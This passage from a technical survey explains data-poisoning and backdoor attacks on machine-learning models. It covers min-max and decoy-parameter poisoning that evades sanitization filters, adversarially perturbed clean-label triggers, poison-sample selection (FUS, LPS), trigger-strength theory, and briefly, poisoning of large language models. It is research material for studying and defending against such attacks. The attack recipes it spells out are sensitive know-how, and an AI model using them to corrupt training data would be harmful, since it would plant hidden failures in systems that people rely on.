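The approximation holds if the training set is large and the model does not overfit, so that its loss on clean training data is close to its loss on new data. The inequality holds because a loss is never negative, so adding the poison's loss cannot decrease the sum. A further assumption is that the filter removes few important clean points.

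The right-hand side is the function that the victim minimises. If the attacker maximises it too, the problem becomes

$$\max_{P\subseteq\mathcal{F}}\;\min_\theta\;\big(L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+r\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta,P)\big)$$

Here the attacker moves first and the victim responds, as in real poisoning. Steinhardt and colleagues then swap the order, so that the model comes first and the poison responds to it, as in adversarial training. The second player has the advantage of knowing the first player's choice, so the swap can only raise the value. It also makes the attacker's part much easier. Once θ is fixed, the poisoned points no longer influence one another through training, and the attacker can put all of them at the single allowed point with the highest loss. The swapped problem is

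$$\min_\theta\;\Big(L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+r\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\Big)$$

### Finding the poison

The algorithm solves the swapped problem one step at a time:

1. It starts with all parameters at zero.
2. It finds the allowed point, including its label, that has the highest loss under the current model. For an SVM, this is the point with the lowest margin, and a standard solver finds it separately for each label.
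3. It takes a training step that lowers the clean loss plus $r$ times the loss at this point.
4. It keeps the point as poison and returns to step two, until it has as many points as the attacker may add.

The collected points form the attack here, whereas adversarial training discards its perturbed images. The victim later trains a new model on these points together with the clean data.

The algorithm also gives the defender an upper bound on the training loss that any attack could cause. At every step, it computes a bound by adding the clean loss to $r$ times the worst point's loss, and it keeps the lowest bound so far. For convex losses, Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the gap between this lowest bound and the training loss caused by the collected poison shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows.

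Steinhardt and colleagues tested linear SVMs protected by two filters. One removes points too far from the centre of their class, and the other removes points too far out along the line between the two class centres. In the first experiments, the filters used the true centres, which a real defender would not know. They give the amount of poison as a percentage of the clean data, so adding 3% makes poison 2.9% of the final training set, and adding 30% makes it 23%.

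Two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish called Dogfish, proved hard to poison. Even with 30% added poison, no attack tested raised the test error above 4%, and the certified limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for Dogfish. A set of 25,000 IMDB reviews, labelled as positive or negative, was far more vulnerable. Adding only 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have almost 90,000 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gives the attacker many ways to build damaging points that pass the filters.

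More realistic filters, which estimate the class centres from the poisoned data, gave weaker protection. Up to 5% poison was still certifiably harmless on the two image sets. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift the estimated centres and so change what the filter let through, which raised the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and to 22% on Dogfish. This attack needed a more elaborate search, because the best poison no longer sits at a single point when it also affects the filter.

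Steinhardt and colleagues say their bounds do not hold for non-convex losses, which excludes neural networks, because an attacker could steer training into a bad local minimum. Recent work seeks guarantees that do not depend on approximations. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents what it calls the first general framework for sound and complete certification of standard, unmodified training. A sound method certifies only cases in which no allowed attack would succeed, and a complete one certifies all such cases.

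### What the substitution loses

In the one-number model, an attacker can maximise the total training loss and still fail to change the model the victim learns. Suppose the attacker puts half the poison at −1 and half at 1. The two halves pull θ equally in opposite directions, so it stays at 0, its value without the attack. The training loss, leaving out the constant, is then 0.25, the highest that any allowed poison can give.

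| Poison | Trained θ | Total training loss | Increase in clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at −1, half at 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| All at 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Putting all the poison at 1 does the most harm but gives a lower training loss, because the model moves towards the poison and fits it better. For poison at the two ends, with average position $m$, the training loss is 0.25 − 0.05$m^2$ and the increase in clean loss is 0.04$m^2$. Any change that raises the training loss, the attacker's substitute goal, therefore reduces the harm to clean loss, which is the real goal.

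The algorithm finds the useless split by itself. At θ = 0, the points −1 and 1 have the same loss. If it picks 1, a training step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to 0.05. The worst point is now −1, and the next step moves θ to about −0.01, which makes 1 the worst point again. The algorithm keeps alternating and collects equal numbers of the two points.

The result is still correct as a guarantee, since the true maximum increase in clean loss is 0.04, below the bound of 0.25. Relying on the substitute goal only makes a defender too cautious, but an attacker who relies on it may achieve nothing.

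How well the substitution works in practice depends on whether the model can fit the poison. On the digits and Dogfish, Steinhardt and colleagues found that the trained SVM fitted the poison almost perfectly, except when there was very little of it. Because of this close fit, the poison added almost nothing to the training loss, so the clean loss was close to the total and the substitution worked well. The one-number model, by contrast, cannot fit −1 and 1 at the same time, so nearly all the loss the attacker gains is on the poison itself.

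### Decoy parameters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) found the same failure at low poisoning ratios, where the victim model may fit the clean data but not the poison. The poison's loss then stays high, so a defender can also detect it easily by training a model on all the data and discarding the points it fits badly.

Their solution is to decide in advance where the model should end up. The attacker picks decoy parameters, which describe a model with high test error but a low loss on the clean training data, and accepts only poison that has a low loss under them:

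$$\ell(f_{\theta_{\text{decoy}}}(x),y)\le\tau$$

The rest of the algorithm stays the same. It still looks for the point with the highest loss under the current model, but only among points that the decoy model fits well. These points pull the victim model towards the decoy, and once the victim model reaches it, the points no longer look unusual.

In the one-number model, if the decoy is 0.2 and τ is 0.64, the loss of the point 1 under that decoy, then poison must lie between −0.6 and 1. Starting from θ = 0, the worst allowed point is 1, and it remains the worst until θ reaches 0.2, where the pulls of the poison and the clean data cancel out. With small steps, the algorithm therefore puts all its poison at 1, which is the best attack. A τ of 1.44 would readmit the point −1 and with it the useless split.

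This example assumes that the attacker knows a good decoy. To find candidates, Koh and colleagues trained models on the clean data plus several copies of selected test examples with flipped labels. They varied the selection and the number of copies, then discarded clearly inferior candidates. They tried all the remaining decoys, 48 for a spam dataset of 4,137 Enron e-mails and 18 for the IMDB reviews.

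They compared the improved min-max attack with two others. The influence attack uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) optimality conditions to follow the gradient through training. The KKT attack uses these conditions in reverse, fixing the decoy parameters and looking for poison that makes the training gradient zero there. Each attack added poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The victim used one of five outlier filters, each of which removed 5% of every class. The error rates below are for the filter that worked best against each attack.

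| Attack | Test error on Enron | Test error on IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max with decoys | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The influence attack did worst, even though it optimises the real goal. It improves a starting point step by step and can get stuck in a poor local solution. It reached about 21% on Enron when the attacker also updated the filter estimate during the search. For these linear models, optimising a substitute goal efficiently therefore worked better than optimising the real goal slowly and unreliably.

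The decoys account for much of the min-max attack's success. Without them, but with the other improvements, the filter that removes badly fitted points held the error on Enron to 10.0%. Koh and colleagues also describe a burn-in period, in which the algorithm trains the model without keeping any points. This addresses a doubt raised in the published NeurIPS reviews of the earlier paper, *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). One reviewer saw no clear reason why points from the first steps should make good poison.

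Unlike the other two attacks, the min-max attack chooses each poisoned point's label during the optimisation, so it extends easily to more than two classes. On all ten handwritten digits, it raised the error of a linear SVM from 7.5% to 13.7%, again with 3% poisoned data.

These attackers had the clean training data, the test set and the victim's training procedure. When Koh and colleagues changed the strength of the regularisation, a penalty on large weights, the min-max attack held up best of the three attacks. When the penalty was a tenth of what the attacker expected, the min-max attack still produced 22% error on Enron against the filter based on distance from the class centre, compared with less than 10% for the influence attack. If the victim trained with a different optimiser or loss function, however, the filter that removes badly fitted points greatly reduced the damage from all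 three attacks, because the attacker had chosen poison that one particular model would fit and the victim now had a different model.

The min-max attack has fewer uses than the other attacks because it substitutes the training loss for the test loss, which works only if the attacker wants to raise the error on ordinary data. For targeted poisoning, Koh and colleagues recommend the influence and KKT attacks, which can be aimed at any set of test examples. The total training loss also poorly reflects the goal of a backdoor attacker, who wants the victim model to fit the poison and keep its clean accuracy.

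### Zero-sum and non-zero-sum attacks on neural networks

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) examines whether the substitution also works for neural networks. It describes poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The game is zero-sum if both sides use the total training loss. If the attacker instead maximises the loss on separate clean validation data, the game is non-zero-sum and is the original bilevel problem.

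Their own attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), is non-zero-sum. It uses the same derivative as the optimality-condition method, but calculates it during the surrogate's training rather than after it. By default, the surrogate takes 20 training steps for every step on the poison. TGDA trains a second neural network to turn training images into poisoned versions, so it can produce thousands at once rather than optimising each one individually. The images keep their original labels, so this is a clean-label attack.

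Lu and colleagues then trained victim models from scratch on all ten handwritten digits, with a poison set 3% the size of the clean data. The table gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Attack | Attacker's goal | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | None (no optimisation) | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Basic min-max | Training loss | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
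| Min-max with decoys | Training loss, with a decoy constraint | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Back-gradient | Validation loss | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| TGDA | Validation loss | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

On logistic regression, the min-max attack with decoys did exactly as well as TGDA. On the two networks, only TGDA had a clear effect, and accuracy after the basic min-max attack was slightly higher than without poison. Lu and colleagues blame the zero-sum formulation for the basic attack's failure. They say decoys help so little on the networks because good ones are hard to find. Attackers usually obtain decoys by flipping labels, which barely affects a neural network.

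The table does not isolate the effect of the formulation, though. Back-gradient optimisation is also non-zero-sum, yet it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.09 points, so a non-zero-sum goal is evidently not enough on its own. TGDA differs from the other attacks in generating poison in batches with a neural network, giving the surrogate more training between updates, and keeping the true labels. For the older optimised attacks, Lu and colleagues used the original code, which builds poison point by point. A fair test of the formulation would run TGDA twice, changing only the attacker's goal.

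Lu and colleagues varied the size of the training set while keeping the poison at 3%, and found that both back-gradient optimisation and the 2012 attack on SVMs became less effective as the set grew. Earlier results from 100 or 1,000 training examples therefore probably overstate what these attacks would do to a full dataset. The attacks also need more computation as the set grows. Back-gradient optimisation took 2,153 hours to poison the convolutional network, compared with 246 for the min-max attack with decoys and 75 for TGDA.

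On CIFAR-10, TGDA lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.95% to 89.41% with 3% poisoned data. MetaPoison, a targeted attack that Lu and colleagues adapted for the comparison, lowered it to 92.90%. Both attacks are non-zero-sum, so this experiment doesn't show whether the zero-sum or non-zero-sum formulation is better. Lu and colleagues consider the zero-sum form workable, and perhaps the only viable one, for "unlearnable examples", where someone perturbs most or all of a dataset before releasing it so that models trained on it perform badly on normal data.

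## Making or choosing hard images to poison

A backdoor forms only if the victim model learns the trigger. If the rest of the image is enough to predict the assigned label, the model may not learn the trigger, because doing so hardly lowers the training loss. Some attacks therefore use poisoned images that the model cannot easily fit without the trigger. One attack makes such images by adversarial perturbation, and another, learnable poisoning sample selection (LPS), chooses them from the dataset by min-max optimisation.

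Hard images also have more influence on training. A classifier gives each class a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the labelled class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class. The size of this gradient is 0.01 when p is 0.99, but 0.9 when p is 0.1. The gradient for a misclassified image can therefore be 90 times as large as the gradient for an image that the model already classifies correctly.

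### Adversarial perturbations before the trigger

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, by Alexander Turner, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Mądry, studies clean-label attacks because wrong labels are easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean CIFAR-10 images and used it to rank a training set containing 100 mislabelled poisoned images by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned images, whereas a random sample of 300 would include fewer than one on average.

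Stamping the trigger on correctly labelled images avoids this problem but plants almost no backdoor. Even with 1,250 stamped images, a quarter of the target class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. Turner and colleagues therefore make the images harder first:

1. They train a surrogate model by adversarial training.
2. They take images of the target class and use PGD, with 100 steps, to raise the surrogate's loss on the correct label.
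3. They add the trigger to each perturbed image and keep its label.

Step two looks for the perturbed image

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)$$

The distance $\|x'-x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Turner and colleagues set ε to 300. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 5.4. Larger perturbations gave higher success rates but made the labels less plausible. At 300, every image they inspected still matched its label.

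The attack perturbs images using only the maximising half of adversarial training. The attacker runs PGD on a fixed surrogate and does not retrain it on the results. Min-max optimisation is used earlier, to train the surrogate. Turner and colleagues preferred an adversarially trained surrogate because large perturbations made on such a model tend to resemble another class. The attack still worked, though less well, with a surrogate of a very different design trained on CINIC-10, a separate dataset with the same ten classes.

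Developers often train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of their images, which can cut off a trigger in one corner. In tests with such copies, the one-corner trigger barely worked, but a trigger repeated in all four corners succeeded more often than it did without the flips and crops. Turner and colleagues conjecture that flipping and cropping make the whole task harder, so the model depends more on the trigger.

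The trigger can also be faint. Instead of replacing pixels with black and white, Turner and colleagues raised or lowered the existing pixel values by 16. The attack failed with 75 poisoned images but could succeed with 300 or more. An attacker can put the faint trigger in the poisoned training images and use the full black-and-white pattern at test time. Whenever the faint trigger worked on more than 20% of test images, the full pattern worked on nearly all of them.

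### How the model comes to depend on the trigger

Turner and colleagues tracked the loss on 300 poisoned automobile images during training. With the trigger, the loss was similar to that on clean images and often well below it. Without the trigger, the loss on the same images stayed high until the end of training, so the model had not learned to recognise them by their content. When they poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class, the model misclassified the entire class when the trigger was absent.

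Making the content hard to recognise is not enough. A little random noise under the trigger made the attack stronger, but a lot of noise made it ineffective. Turner and colleagues also used a generative network to shift each image a fifth of the way towards another class. These images were also hard to classify, but adversarial perturbations, especially large ones, worked better.

Their explanation is that heavy noise and blur remove the image's features, so the model can fit the label by learning only a weak link between the trigger and the label. On a sharp test image, the content outweighs that link. An adversarial perturbation instead adds features of a wrong class, so the model has to give the trigger enough weight to override them.

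### Choosing images by forgetting events

An attacker who can change labels can leave the images as they are and choose which ones to poison. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) write this choice as a bilevel problem in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*. The attacker looks for the set of a given size that maximises the trained model's attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy close to an unpoisoned model's. Solving this directly would require a training run for every candidate set.

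Li and colleagues' filtering-and-updating strategy (FUS), first published in 2022, counts forgetting events instead. A forgetting event occurs when the model assigns a poisoned image to the target class after one epoch (a full pass through the training data) but not after the next. In a VGG-13 network trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% added poison, about 62% of the poisoned images were never forgotten. They could remove somewhat under 60% of the poison, starting with the least forgotten images, with almost no effect on the attack. The attack weakened most when they started with the most forgotten images.

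FUS keeps the pool of poisoned images at its final size while it searches for the best ones. A single trial with a very large pool would not identify them, because with more poison the model learns the trigger so easily that the number of images it forgets repeatedly hardly grows. FUS trains a model on a random poison set, discards the images with the fewest forgetting events, and replaces them with new random ones. It repeats this 15 times, and the discarded share falls from nearly a half to a tenth.

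Li and colleagues tested the selected images on 16 combinations of network, optimiser and training settings, only one of which they had used for the search. With poison equal to 1% of the clean data, FUS had an average success rate of 92.3%, compared with 87.1% for random choice. The gain was smaller when the attacker could choose from only a quarter of the training set, where FUS averaged 89.7%.

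### Selection as a min-max problem

Zhu and colleagues object that FUS compares images only within a small pool and needs a full training run for each round. Their own method, LPS, ranks the whole dataset in every round. It starts from the victim's loss with a poisoning mask $m$ and makes the mask an opponent of the surrogate's parameters θ:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{m}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big((1-m_i)\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+m_i\,\ell(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i),y_t)\Big)$$

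The mask must satisfy three constraints:

- The number of ones matches the poisoning ratio.
- No image comes from the target class.
- Every other class contributes the same share of its images.

At a ratio of 0.216% on CIFAR-10, for example, LPS chooses 12 images from each of the nine other classes. These constraints are for an all-to-one attack, and Zhu and colleagues adapt them for all-to-all and clean-label attacks. The algorithm alternates between the two problems:

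1. It starts with a random mask and random surrogate parameters.
2. It trains the surrogate for one epoch on the data that the current mask defines.
3. It holds the surrogate fixed and finds the mask with the highest loss.
4. It returns to step two, and after 15 rounds it outputs the last mask.

The attacker then poisons the images in that mask, releases the dataset and no longer needs the surrogate. The algorithm ends by choosing a mask, so the surrogate never trains on the final one. At a poisoning rate of 0.216%, the surrogate may train on up to 1,620 different poisoned images over the 15 rounds, while the victim model trains on the same 108 for all 100 epochs. The surrogate's losses are therefore only a rough guide to how the poisoned images will affect the victim model.

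The training loss is also a poor substitute for a backdoor attacker's goal, which requires the victim to fit the poison. To connect the two, Zhu and colleagues assume that if a model learns the backdoor from hard images, the backdoor will also work on easier ones. They support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it.

### Why the inner problem has an exact solution

A CIFAR-10 training set has an enormous number of possible masks, but LPS does not have to search through them. With θ fixed, the loss separates into two sums:

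$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}m_i\Big(\ell(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i),y_t)-\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\Big)$$

The left-hand sum is the same for every mask. In the right-hand sum, each poisoned image adds its own fixed amount, its triggered loss minus its clean loss, so the best mask selects the images with the largest differences. Because each class has its own quota, the program ranks the images within each class and selects the highest-ranked ones to fill it.

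Suppose a class has four images and the attacker may poison two of them.

| Image | Triggered loss | Clean loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| B | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| D | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

LPS chooses A and D. Image B has the highest triggered loss, but poisoning it would remove its clean loss of 1.5 from the total. The four losses add up to 2.9 + 1.5 + 0.05 + 2.0 = 6.45 with A and D poisoned, compared with 6.35 with A and B poisoned.

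LPS subtracts the clean loss because the poisoned image replaces the original. If the attacker instead added triggered copies and kept the originals, the total would include every clean loss whichever images were chosen, and by the same reasoning the attacker would select A and B. Li and colleagues add copies in their own experiments, so Zhu and colleagues changed FUS to replace the originals for their comparison.

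This ranking finds the worst mask for the current surrogate exactly, whereas PGD in adversarial training only approximates the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem therefore applies more cleanly here, at least where the loss is smooth and no two masks tie for worst. However, the theorem describes the gradient at the current parameters, and LPS takes about 390 training steps before it updates the mask.

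### Results on CIFAR-10

Besides BadNets, Zhu and colleagues tested four triggers, again with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ResNet-34 as the victim. Blended mixes a faint second image into the whole picture. SIG adds a regular wave pattern and is a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. SSBA hides a different pattern in each image, and Trojan-WM uses a watermark that the attacker optimises to activate chosen neurons. The table gives mean success rates and standard deviations over three runs at a poisoning ratio of 0.216%.

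| Attack | Random | FUS | LPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 62.57 ± 5.15% | 64.67 ± 5.88% | 76.41 ± 5.03% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 0.93 ± 0.22% | 1.03 ± 0.13% | 36.64 ± 2.71% |
| Blended, all-to-one | 50.65 ± 4.05% | 51.13 ± 2.83% | 64.60 ± 4.51% |
| Blended, all-to-all | 9.32 ± 1.25% | 6.67 ± 0.49% | 34.60 ± 2.34% |
| SIG, clean-label | 11.98 ± 0.75% | 16.06 ± 3.16% | 32.67 ± 3.06% |
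| SSBA, all-to-one | 2.06 ± 0.15% | 2.02 ± 0.45% | 2.30 ± 0.51% |
| Trojan-WM, all-to-one | 80.04 ± 7.19% | 78.85 ± 4.70% | 94.32 ± 0.81% |

LPS has the highest average for every attack, although its lead for SSBA is within the noise. The paper's text gives a gain of 30.61 points over FUS for all-to-all BadNets, but the two averages differ by 35.61, so the text probably contains a wrong digit.

For four of the seven attacks, LPS at a ratio of 0.216% came within six points of random choice at 0.432%, so good selection helped almost as much as doubling the poison. For SIG, LPS at the lower ratio clearly beat random choice at the higher one, which reached 18.72%.

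At the lowest ratio, 0.054%, selection made little difference except for SIG, which improved from 3.48% to 11.38%. All-to-one BadNets succeeded on 0.77% of triggered images with LPS and 0.86% with random choice, and FUS did slightly better than LPS for all-to-one Blended. Zhu and colleagues conclude that so few images with a fixed trigger carry too little information, whichever ones the attacker picks. At 0.864%, random choice already works well for many attacks, which leaves less room for improvement. LPS raised all-to-one BadNets from 89.21% to 91.62% at that ratio, and the all-to-all version from 75.54% to 80.18%.

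Repeated experiments gave different figures under what appear to be the same conditions. LPS scored 76.41%, 80.58% and 81.94% for all-to-one BadNets at 0.216%. Its lead over random choice was stable for BadNets, at 14 points in one experiment and 12 in another, but fell from 14 points to under 7 for Blended.

The gains on larger datasets were uneven. On CIFAR-100, with one poisoned image per class, LPS raised BadNets from 8.09% to 17.98%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it raised BadNets only from 60.52% to 61.22% with five poisoned images per class, but raised Blended from 66.73% to 82.76% with one per class.

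### The effect of the constraints

To test the constraints, Zhu and colleagues first allowed images from the target class and then also dropped the equal shares per class.

| Selection method | BadNets at 0.216% | Trojan-WM at 0.216% | Blended at 0.432% | SSBA at 0.432% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPS with all constraints | 80.58% | 93.27% | 87.20% | 23.29% |
| LPS, target class allowed | 75.33% | 89.91% | 85.72% | 21.18% |
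| LPS, equal shares also dropped | 71.47% | 87.80% | 82.71% | 20.36% |
| FUS | 68.01% | 77.63% | 79.06% | 14.86% |

Target-class images are poor choices because the model can fit them without the trigger. Plain stamping fails in a clean-label attack for the same reason.

Even without either constraint, LPS did better than FUS for all four attacks. But the constraints account for a large part of its lead, from about a third for SSBA and Trojan-WM to nearly three quarters for BadNets. FUS leaves out some classes on Tiny-ImageNet, and an attacker could impose the same constraints on it. The main comparison therefore overstates what min-max optimisation itself contributes. For BadNets, LPS without constraints scored 71.47%, and random choice reached 69.73% in a separate experiment, so the contribution may be small.

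### Rounds and cost

Zhu and colleagues tried between 1 and 50 rounds and found that the results were high and stable between 10 and 20. With 15 rounds of one epoch each, LPS trains the surrogate for 15 epochs. FUS, as they ran it, trains a new surrogate for 60 epochs in each of ten rounds, or 600 epochs in total. LPS also calculates every image's loss in each round, but this requires no training and takes much less computation.

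Li and colleagues have since developed FUS++, which needs less computation than FUS. It first narrows the candidates with a quick calculation and then needs only two rounds. Its average success rate over the 16 training settings was 92.3%, the same as FUS achieved with 15 rounds. Neither group compared LPS with FUS++, so it is unknown which selects better images.

### Success rates after defences

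Zhu and colleagues applied six defences to models poisoned at 0.216%. Fine-tuning continues training on clean images. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, then fine-tunes the model. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) removes parts of the network that react too strongly to small input changes. I-BAU itself uses min-max optimisation. Each cell below gives the success rate with random choice, followed by the rate with LPS.

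| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | CLP | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 69.7 / 81.9% | 35.8 / 51.5% | 3.9 / 10.9% | 9.6 / 39.3% | 2.2 / 7.0% |
| Blended | 53.2 / 59.7% | 33.3 / 34.7% | 24.4 / 28.0% | 32.5 / 37.7% | 9.8 / 9.2% |
| SIG | 12.6 / 41.3% | 12.6 / 38.0% | 10.8 / 36.6% | 15.5 / 48.7% | 3.0 / 7.9% |
| Trojan-WM | 89.4 / 93.8% | 86.4 / 86.9% | 46.6 / 30.1% | 2.7 / 59.2% | 7.3 / 9.7% |

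Zhu and colleagues infer that good selection probably makes an attack more resistant to defences. Most attack success rates after a defence are higher with LPS than with random choice, but they were also higher before it. Fine-tuning reduced LPS's lead for Blended from 6.5 points to 1.4, and after fine-pruning, Trojan-WM did worse with LPS than with random choice. The best evidence for greater resistance is the result with CLP, which nearly eliminated Trojan-WM with random choice but left its success rate at 59.2% with LPS.

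I-BAU reduced the success rate of every attack to 12% or less under every selection method, including FUS, but it also lowered clean accuracy from about 94% to between 76% and 89%. Of the other two defences, Neural Attention Distillation reduced the success rate of BadNets with LPS to 7.3%, and Anti-Backdoor Learning cut clean accuracy to 77% or less.

### Are the selected images hard?

Zhu and colleagues found that the images LPS selects from Tiny-ImageNet have clear, characteristic features that are easy to remember, so these images are not hard in the ordinary sense. They infer that LPS tends to select images that the model classifies confidently without the trigger. This follows from the ranking, which subtracts the clean loss. A low clean loss means that the surrogate classifies the image easily, as with image A in the example, whose clean loss is 0.1.

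In Turner and colleagues' attack, by contrast, the content is hard to recognise. In both attacks, though, the content contradicts the assigned label. A clear image of a frog labelled "truck" already has this contradiction, but a clean-label attacker starts with a clear image of a truck labelled "truck" and has to add features of another class to create it. In both cases, the model can fit the label only if the trigger outweighs the content.

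This explanation accounts for more of the evidence than hardness alone, including the failure of heavy noise, but no experiment has isolated it. An attacker could test it by ranking images by clean loss and ignoring the triggered loss. If contradiction is what matters, this ranking should work almost as well as LPS. Zhu and colleagues' ablations don't test this because they keep the same score and change only the constraints and the number of rounds.

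Li and colleagues found that, for most target classes, FUS selected more images from a visibly similar class than from any other, which seems to point the other way. When the target was "truck", 18.8% of the selected images were automobiles, which contradict that label less than frogs do. However, random images with the same class proportions did no better (83.7%) than ordinary random choice (84.0%), while the images FUS selected reached 90.8%, so the proportions alone do not explain the gain.

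The advantage also depends on the trigger, because images that suit one trigger may not suit another. Li and colleagues selected images with one trigger and then attacked with another. Images selected with a "Hello Kitty" picture as the trigger also worked well with other triggers, but those selected with a rainbow-coloured tube did not. Both FUS and LPS take the trigger into account when selecting images.

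Zhu and colleagues also report that the victim model rarely forgets the images LPS selects, and they connect few forgetting events with a backdoor that generalises better. FUS is based on the opposite assumption and keeps the images forgotten most often. Both can be true, because FUS compares images within one training run, while Zhu and colleagues compare whole poison sets in separate runs. Within a run, the model may still have something to learn from a forgotten image. But a poison set that is effective for learning the trigger will have few forgetting events because the model has learned the trigger, even if each image was difficult at first.

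### The strength of the trigger

A trigger that is too strong can also make poison too easy to fit. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh et al., 2026) analyses an attacker who can choose any trigger strength for the training data but has a fixed strength at test time, for example because a sticker on a road sign is limited in size.

Their theory uses two classes, labelled +1 and −1, whose examples scatter around the means μ and −μ. The attacker takes a share φ of the training set from the −1 class, adds the trigger αv to each example and changes its label to +1. Here v is the trigger's direction, with length 1, and α is its strength. The victim trains a linear model with a penalty on large weights. The success of the attack depends on how much weight the model gives to the direction v. For the squared loss, and a trigger direction unrelated to the class means, this weight is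 approximately

$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2}$$

where A, B and C are positive and do not depend on α. The weight rises at first, peaks at α = √(B/C) and then falls towards zero. The result holds when the number of features and the number of examples are both large and of similar size.

An attack trained with a strong trigger can fail if the trigger is weaker at test time. Suppose the trigger has to add 2 to the model's score to override the content. At a training strength of 0.5 this takes a weight of 4, but at a strength of 2 a weight of 1 is enough. If the test strength is 0.5, the weight of 1 adds only 0.5 to the score and the attack fails. A trigger that is too weak in training also fails, because the penalty keeps the model from giving it the large weight it would need.

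The best trigger strength also depends on the amount of poison, φ. In Flynn and colleagues' formulas, it is roughly proportional to 1/√φ when φ is small, so an attacker with a quarter of the poison should train with a trigger about twice as strong. Clean accuracy rises with trigger strength, since the model can fit strongly marked poison without distorting the rest of its decision rule. A trigger of a given strength works best along the direction in which the data vary least.

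All three patterns also appeared in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. The attacker poisoned 5% of the data, and the results are averages over 25 runs. The proofs cover only linear models, so this experiment is the main evidence that the theory applies to neural networks.

Turner and colleagues' attack worked with a faint trigger in training and a full one at test time, which is consistent with this theory. When they increased the trigger's strength in training and testing together, success rose and then levelled off, without the decline that Flynn and colleagues found with a fixed test strength.

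The theory gives limited support to the idea behind LPS. It confirms that a model learns little about the trigger from poison that is too easy to fit, and shows that poison can also be too hard. It does not cover which images to choose, because the attacker it describes takes poisoned examples from the −1 class without ranking them.

### Interactions between poisoned images

LPS scores each image independently of which other images it selects. This makes the exact solution possible, but it leaves out how the images act together during training. Li and colleagues found that such effects can be large. They measured what they call curvature, which is how much the loss gradient with respect to the image changes when the trigger is added, and found that FUS tends to select images with low curvature.

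Li and colleagues then selected images directly by curvature. The 500 images with the lowest curvature and the 500 with the highest each produced a weaker backdoor than 500 random images. But 500 images drawn at random from the 5,000 with the lowest curvature did better than both random choice and FUS. Li and colleagues think the strict ranking failed because the images lacked variety, and FUS++ uses the looser filter as its first step. LPS selects an equal share of images from each class for a similar purpose, although the images it selects within each class are more alike than those FUS selects.

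*Pick Your Poison* (2026) studies how to choose poisoned examples for large language models, where each example pairs a trigger with a target behaviour. It argues that, if interactions between examples are strong, an attacker may have to optimise the poison set as a whole instead of ranking examples one by one. Its method, SAILS, repeatedly proposes, scores and audits candidate sets. The search aims for high attack success with as few queries as possible, whereas LPS uses the training loss as a proxy for attack success.

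## Training a trigger and a surrogate model in turns

LPS keeps the trigger fixed and looks for images that raise the surrogate's loss. LIRA and COMBAT, two backdoor attacks on image classifiers, instead train a neural network that generates the trigger. They alternate between training this generator and training a classifier, much as adversarial training alternates between updating perturbations and updating a model. Here, though, both steps help the attacker, because each makes the classifier more likely to link the trigger with the target class.

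Suppose a model has a single weight, equal to 2, and a pattern can appear in a training image with a strength between −0.1 and 0.1. The model's margin for the image's label is the weight times the strength. In adversarial training, the inner step picks −0.1, which gives the highest logistic loss, and a training step with a learning rate of 1 then lowers the weight to 1.945. Repeating the two steps shrinks the weight towards zero, so the model learns to ignore the pattern. A generator that minimises the same loss as the model picks 0.1 instead, and the training step raises the weight to 2.045. Each further round makes the model depend more on the pattern, which is what a backdoor attacker wants.

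### LIRA

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, assume that the attacker controls training and hands the finished model to the victim. Their generator $g$, with parameters ξ, computes a separate perturbation for each image, so the triggered image is $T_\xi(x) = x + g_\xi(x)$. No pixel value may change by more than ε. The attacker solves

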